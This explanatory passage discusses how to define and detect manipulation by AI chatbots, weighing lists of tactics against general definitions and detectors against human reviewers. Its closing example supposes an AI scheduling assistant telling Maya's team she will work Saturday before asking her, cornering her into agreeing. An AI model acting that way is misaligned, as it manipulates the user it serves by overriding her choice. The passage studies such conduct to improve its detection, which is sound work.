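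A definition can also justify exceptions. A developer who knows that a ban on guilt appeals is meant to protect people's reasoning can exempt appeals that the facts warrant, such as a chatbot reminding the hit-and-run driver of the cyclist's injuries.

A list and a general definition can work together: detectors look for the listed tactics, and reviewers apply the definition to whatever the detectors flag. If reviewers cleared nine out of ten false alarms, the share of innocent conversations that ended in an accusation would fall from 18% to about 2%. The reviewers would have to be better at applying a general definition than the detectors Jiang and colleagues tested, and they would still miss any manipulation the detectors hadn't flagged.

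A definition can have gaps too. Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to fill weekend shifts, and the assistant tells Maya's team that she is working on Saturday before it asks her whether she can. Maya would rather stay at home, but she correctly judges that working is now better than letting her colleagues down. The Mistake Account does not count this as manipulation, just as it does not count the camping trip. A list can include "announcing a commitment before the user has made it" as soon as someone reports a case, whether or not a theory explains why it belongs there.
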